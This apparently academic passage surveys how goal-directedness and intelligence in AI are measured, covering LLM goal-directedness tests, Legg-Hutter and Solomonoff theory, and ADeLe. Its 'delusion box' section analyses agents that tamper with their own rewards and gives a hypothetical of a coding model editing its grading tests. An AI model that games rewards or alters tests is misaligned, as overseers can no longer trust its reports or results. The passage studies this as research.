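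### Tests of language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) present the main test of goal-directedness in language models in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their test does not use either of the two formal criteria above, or Kosoy's. They object that earlier measures, including that of Orseau and colleagues and MEG, which Tom Everitt helped to develop, do not separate goal-directedness from ability.

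The objection is fair. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might correctly locate the cheese only 80% of the time and always go where it thinks the cheese is. It tries as hard as possible, but its MEG is only 0.19. Everitt and colleagues would compare its performance with what a mouse of the same ability could achieve. Their score is

$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R_{\max} - R_0}$$

where $R$ is the system's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\max}$ is the best result possible with the system's own abilities. The mouse with the poor sense of smell gets the full score of 1.

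To estimate $R_{\max}$, the researchers split each task into parts and tested the parts separately. In one task, the model has several blocks of unknown height and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so measuring repeatedly and averaging gives a better estimate. In a separate task, the model only has to find the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors, then ran 10,000 simulations of how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building.

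Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 cm high. The best tower is 17 cm, and a random one averages 15.3 cm. If the simulation predicts an average of 16.7 cm and the model's real towers average 16.0 cm, the model scores about 0.5, which means it used about half of the advantage its measuring skills would have given it.

Other tasks required splitting blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these tasks, the model also had to build the towers. When it did, there was a 20% chance that a random action would replace its own and a 20% chance that a distracting Wikipedia passage would appear. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 3 to 5 blocks and 30 runs of each setup.

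Most models did not fully use their abilities, even on these simple tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their remaining shortfall could be due to chance. Models often took too few measurements when they had to estimate heights as just one step in a larger task. Each model's scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging models to try harder helped only somewhat. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies.

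Unlike an ordinary benchmark, this test gave some evidence of whether a model with a low score could have done better. But the score depends on the assumption that a model could combine its skills without loss. A model that forgets the first block's height while measuring the third would look unmotivated, although its problem is memory. Everitt and colleagues report that low scores are not due only to longer contexts, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. The method also works only for tasks that researchers can divide into parts whose combined effect is easy to simulate.

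Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether models keep to a goal over time. They stated a goal in the instructions and then exposed the model to competing objectives. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Models drifted more as they became more prone to repeating patterns in a long context. In this test the examiner already knows the goal and measures how closely the model follows it, so the results do not address Orseau and colleagues' question of whether a system should be described as having a goal at all.

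Work on AI policy also uses no formal measure. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade systems in words on four scales, for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They profile AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and Waymo's self-driving cars. A regulator can apply such scales to a deployed product today, but cannot apply any of the three formal criteria.

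### From behavior to internal representations

A gridworld experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had nearly everything that MEG requires. The researchers asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal in grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The model could see the whole grid, and the researchers knew the goal and estimated the probability of each action from repeated runs. They cite MEG, but instead of calculating it, they counted how often the model chose a best move and measured how far its choices were from an optimal policy.

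The model made more mistakes in larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

A useless key had more effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the door was removed, the key served no purpose, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% without the key.

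The formal criteria were meant to answer the kind of question these results raise. "Reach the goal", "collect keys" and "move towards anything that usually matters in games" are competing descriptions of the same behavior, and an observer could compare how well each predicts the moves. In grids this small, the calculation would take little computing time. The comparison would also test the criteria on a system whose behavior, unlike that of the triangle in *Agents and Devices*, the experimenters had not scripted.

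Arghal and colleagues instead trained small networks, called probes, to read the positions of the agent and the goal, along with the model's planned moves, from its internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, and the model's actions mostly fitted this map. After the model reasoned about its move, its activations held more information about the next move and less about the layout and later steps than they had before.

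The map matters because an action that looks wrong in the real grid may be right in the grid as the model represents it. An observer who sees only behaviour would count that action as evidence against the goal. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Bellot and others that differences between a system's picture of the world and the world itself strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from behaviour. They also summarise *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), whose targets include *Agents and Devices* and MEG. It argues that behavioural measures fail when goals are vague or underspecified, under uncertainty, and when several agents interact.

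Probes are also limited because they can show that activations contain information about the goal, but the model may not use that information when it acts. Testing whether it does requires changing the stored information and checking whether the behavior changes with it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests based on such interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores a goal and keeps it stable. By that standard, a system would not count as an agent just because its behavior has a short description.

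## Whether an uncomputable ideal can guide practice

Researchers usually cite the universal intelligence measure without computing it, much as Arghal and colleagues did with MEG. An ideal that nobody computes could still define a concept, set an upper limit, suggest designs or help evaluate real systems. Each use needs its own evidence, because an ideal that defines a concept well can still be useless for evaluating real systems.

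### Definitions and tests

When critics object that nobody can compute their measure, Legg and Hutter reply that it is a definition of intelligence, not a test. They compare it with the definition of randomness. The logician Per Martin-Löf defined an infinite sequence of coin tosses as random if it passes every test for regularity that a program can carry out. Nobody can run all these tests, so statisticians run a few. For example, in 10,000 fair tosses, the number of heads differs from 5,000 by more than 165 only about once in a thousand tries, so a sequence with 5,300 heads is suspicious. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails passes this test, but it fails one that counts how often two neighboring tosses match.

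If randomness meant only passing those two tests, the pattern "heads, heads, tails, tails" repeated forever would count as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define a concept in its strongest form, accept that tests will fall short of it, and keep improving the tests.

Test makers must be able to say that a test went wrong. If intelligence meant a high score on ARC, a program built only for ARC puzzles would be intelligent by definition. But researchers who reject a test result can't appeal to Legg and Hutter's formula, because nobody can evaluate it. The anYnt team, for example, blamed their test partly because they had a low opinion of Q-learning.

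The comparison fails on the choice of reference machine. An infinite sequence $x$ is random exactly when there is some constant $c$ such that

$$K(x_1 \ldots x_n) \ge n - c$$

for every $n$. Changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, so it may require a larger $c$, but the same sequences are random on every machine. The ranking of two agents, as Legg and Hutter concede, can change with the machine.

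A single program can also, at any chosen error rate, eventually reject every sequence that is not random, and a rejected sequence stays rejected even if it passes further tests. An agent's rank, by contrast, can rise or fall with its results in new environments, so more testing can repeatedly reverse the verdict.

A formal definition also lets critics be as precise as the definition, as Legg and Hutter predicted. Hibbard, like Leike and Hutter, could prove how much the scores depend on the reference machine, which nobody could have done for the phrase "a wide range of environments". Researchers therefore learned from the formula that a "wide range" has no meaning until somebody chooses the weights.

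Legg and Hutter also deliberately leave how much computation an agent uses out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. This is reasonable for a definition, but they also say that a key goal of AI is to get the most intelligence out of a given amount of computation, and their measure does not help with that.

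### An upper limit without a number

Legg and Hutter returned to the measure in 2026, when they and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote *From AGI to ASI*, a report on how AI might develop beyond human level. They define AGI as a system with roughly the abilities of a median human. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They use the Legg-Hutter score to argue that both are points on a continuum with AIXI at the end, but call this use "not literal".

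Both definitions make sense without the formula, and the report's numerical forecasts don't use it. For example, the estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year multiplies the observed annual growth in hardware performance per dollar (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times). The score contributes the idea that intelligence has no natural stopping point at the human level. That idea is plausible, but the report also supports it with simpler arguments, such as that programs can be copied exactly and run on faster computers.

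*From AGI to ASI* compares the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern combustion engine. The comparison overstates the theory's usefulness, because engineers can calculate the limit that thermodynamics sets and measure an engine against it. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most 50% of the heat into work, so one that achieves 35% has reached 70% of the limit. Nobody can say what fraction of AIXI's score a program has reached, and the answer would depend on the reference machine.

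Even limits that are known exactly may be too remote to help with practical questions. *From AGI to ASI* lists several that would constrain any superintelligence, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and the halting problem. It also notes that it is hard to tell from these limits whether such a system could do something specific, such as "cure" ageing.

### Designs modelled on the ideal

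AIXI combines a universal predictor with a planner. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that current AI development combines similar parts. Pretraining a large model to predict internet text is a limited form of universal compression, and developers then add planning through reinforcement learning or through software around the model. The paper treats this similarity as some support for the view that current methods could lead to superintelligence, but it describes the arguments as incomplete and inconclusive.

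The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence that the ideal guided anyone. Chess programs combined prediction with planning decades before AIXI. The report concedes that Universal AI, its name for the theory of AIXI, has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. It also says that simply giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic domain, and that progress comes from better prior knowledge, rules of thumb and shortcuts for estimating how good a situation is. AIXI's formula contains none of these shortcuts, because an agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need them.

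Another objection is that a program can move closer to the ideal in one respect and perform worse. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.5 now or follow a ten-step plan that ends in a reward of 1. It believes each step succeeds 99% of the time, but the true figure is 90%. If it looks only one step ahead, it takes the 0.5. If it plans ten steps ahead, as AIXI would, it expects $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90, from the plan and chooses it, but the plan is actually worth $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Planning further ahead makes the agent worse off because its model is still wrong. Something similar may explain why Marek's Dyna-Q agent scored higher on AIQ with less planning.

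Defenders can correctly reply that the agent would do better if it improved its model too, and that the theory describes what happens when every part improves together. But a developer with a fixed budget has to choose which part to improve next, and the theory does not rank the options. *From AGI to ASI* also accepts that a specialised algorithm, such as a large transformer (the type of network behind current language models), may outperform AIXI on any particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is guaranteed to outperform it eventually as the set of tasks grows towards all computable ones, but nobody knows how large the set would have to be.

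According to the report, AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a method for training language models. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. Ordinary benchmark scores do not provide this comparison.

Another objection is that AIXI cannot consider a world that contains itself or another AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents address this problem for the ideal. Working approximations have a similar problem, but in their case it is because their hypotheses are much simpler than the agents themselves. For example, none of MC-AIXI-CTW's prediction trees could describe an opponent running MC-AIXI-CTW.

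### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's theory of prediction seems to be in a stronger position, because its defenders have an answer to each of the two standard complaints. The first complaint is that its predictions depend on the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter reply in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that one can make any sequence long by putting existing knowledge in front of it, in the extreme case all of science. The second complaint is that nobody can compute the predictions. Hutter lists several computable approximations in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), including the speed prior and ordinary file compressors, though he calls the practical approximations crude.

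Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two defences of Solomonoff prediction conflict. The first is that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, which answers the complaint that the prior depends on the choice of machine. The second is that the prior has computable approximations, which answers the complaint that it is uncomputable. But these approximations do not always converge. Someone who uses one therefore can't rely on the first defence, and someone who insists on convergence has to accept that the method is essentially uncomputable.

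The reason comes from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor $P$, there is a sequence $s$ in which each bit is the one that $P$ considers less likely. A program can produce $s$ by running $P$ at each step and outputting the less likely bit. $P$ never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the first 20 bits of $s$ a probability of at most $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

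Now build a second predictor $Q$ that has 99.9% confidence in $P$ and 0.1% confidence that the sequence is $s$. This is also computable, and at first it predicts almost exactly what $P$ does. After 20 bits of $s$, the odds in favor of $s$ are at least

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999 \times 2^{-20}} \approx 1{,}050 \text{ to } 1$$

From then on, $Q$ assigns each correct bit a probability close to 1, while $P$ never assigns it more than 1/2. Their predictions therefore never converge, however much data they are given. The predictions of two exact Solomonoff priors do converge on any computable sequence, because both priors give every such sequence some weight.

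One possible reply is that $s$ is artificial. Producing it takes at least as much computation as running $P$, so if $P$ is a very powerful predictor, such sequences may rarely occur in nature. This is a good defence when predicting the weather but a poor one when predicting opponents, because a poker player who has a copy of the other player's program can make exactly the moves to which the program assigns low probability.

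Practical prediction still seems possible despite the dilemma, since a forecaster can choose a class of plausible patterns and use a method that works well for those. But choosing the class requires a judgment about the world, which the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary. The dilemma changes little for measures of intelligence, because the answer to the first complaint was never available for them. As the dogmatic prior shows, an agent can act on a bad prior forever without seeing evidence against it.

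### The delusion box

A 2011 result is the most promising case of researchers learning something about real agents from ideal ones. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its own observations before it receives them, and asked which kinds of ideal agent would use it. Hibbard summarises their answers in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

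| Agent | What it wants | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | High rewards | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | To reach a goal as quickly as possible | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Observations that it can predict | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | To explore what it does not yet know | Not consistently |

The box gives the reinforcement-learning agent the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle, which is more than it averages without the box. The agent doesn't know at first whether the box exists, but looking for it may still be worthwhile. Suppose the agent has 10,000 cycles left, gets 0.7 per cycle without the box, and would need 50 cycles without reward to find out whether the box exists. It loses $50 \times 0.7 = 35$ in reward by looking. If the box exists, the agent gains 0.3 in each of the remaining 9,950 cycles, or 2,985 in total. Looking is therefore worthwhile if the agent gives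 the box a probability above about 1.2%. With only 100 cycles left, the gain would be at most 15, less than the 35 lost, so looking would never be worthwhile.

This reasoning doesn't require a universal prior or Kolmogorov complexity. Hibbard notes that the arguments apply to reinforcement-learning agents in general, not just AIXI, and that they are written formally but are not complete proofs. Legg and Hutter had already reached the main conclusion in 2007, when they wrote that a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards would give itself the maximum, and compared this to a person taking drugs.

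The idealisation did make it clearer, however, that more intelligence would not stop programs from cheating. People often assume that a program cheats because it is not intelligent enough to understand its task, but Ring and Orseau's agents have unlimited intelligence and still use the box. A less obvious finding was that the outcome depends on what the agent wants. An agent that only wants to predict well uses the box because the box's output is easier to predict than the world, while an agent that seeks knowledge has little to learn from it.

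Later researchers used the idea to design agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents the box as a function $d_s$ that stands between the true reward $\check r$ and the reward $r$ that the agent sees:

$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

Wireheading means stimulating one's own reward system directly, as an animal might through a wire in its brain. If $d_s$ always returns 1, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. The paper's agent is uncertain about its true utility function, so it can treat the observed reward as evidence about what it should want rather than as the thing to maximise. For simplicity, the paper mostly considers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, whereas AIXI plans over its whole lifetime.

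*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses the same problem with causal diagrams. It proposes calculating rewards from the agent's whole history or from its beliefs about the world, so that a single false observation counts for less. One example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The paper labels both this example and the delusion box hypothetical.

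Cases of real programs tampering with their rewards would fit Ring and Orseau's result, but most would not test it. Suppose a coding model edits the tests meant to grade it. It may have worked out that this earns more reward than solving the task, as the theory predicts, or it may have stumbled on the trick during training and been rewarded for repeating it. A better test would give equally capable agents different goals and the same opportunity to tamper. If reward-seeking agents tampered and knowledge-seeking ones did not, this would support the part of the result that goes beyond common sense.

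### A yardstick without an ideal

An ideal would be a good yardstick if scores based on it predicted how systems perform elsewhere. The only sizeable check described so far is C-test ONE's correlation with Epoch's index. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard with ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that predicts whether a language model will answer a particular question correctly. Hernández-Orallo is a coauthor, but ADeLe does not use Kolmogorov complexity.

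Instead, it uses 18 written rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it requires. The amount of work matters because a model that gets 98% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only 82% of the time, although the reasoning is no harder. A separate scale measures how hard it is to guess the answer, since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.

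GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of five people. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much like the ability score in C-test ONE.

For example, a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 in the same three areas, and the model gets 90.5% of the questions right. Questions in the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, require levels around 4 and sometimes 5, and it gets 13.3% right. GPQA, a set of science questions, requires less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH, but the model does slightly worse on it, at 59.1%, because it also requires knowledge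 of the natural and applied sciences.

The researchers trained a simple statistical model for each of 15 language models. It uses a question's ratings to predict the language model's probability of success. They compared it with a Llama model trained further on the text of the questions and with a method based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The table gives averages, weighted towards the stronger models, from a preprint of the same title by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025).

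| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.11) |

The first number in each cell is the AUROC, the chance that the method gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The number in brackets is the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. If the error is 0.04 and the method predicts 80%, the true rate is typically within a few percentage points of 80%.

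The ratings only match the fine-tuned Llama on familiar tasks and do slightly better on new ones. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, which was co-written by one of ADeLe's co-authors, calls the gain in AUROC over fine-tuning marginal and the gain in calibration larger. For each language model, the ratings method also trains in four seconds on a laptop processor once the questions have ratings, while fine-tuning Llama takes 300 hours on a graphics processor.

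Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports an accuracy of about 88% in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will answer a question correctly. The preprint's AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks is also 0.88, but an AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions. An accuracy of 88% would also be less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, and always predicting success would be right just as often.

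The predictions are less accurate on new tasks, where people need them most. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, the AUROC falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still solved a fair share of those at level 5. The evidence covers written benchmark questions, although Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says the method predicts performance on "any tasks". The benchmarks include few tasks in which a model has to act, observe the result and adapt, which is what Legg and Hutter wanted to measure.

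Good predictions also don't prove that the 18 scales correspond to 18 separate abilities, since in the preprint six of the ratings predicted comparably well. The researchers had to choose the scales, and GPT-4o had to interpret them. ADeLe therefore relies on human concepts at least as much as C-test ONE does, and it could not score a thermostat or a rat.

A complexity scale does have one practical advantage in that it has no upper limit. ADeLe's rubrics put every question beyond a certain level into the same category, so Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10. C-test ONE could already separate a 190-bit question from a 300-bit one, although its difficulty values were least reliable at the high end of the scale.
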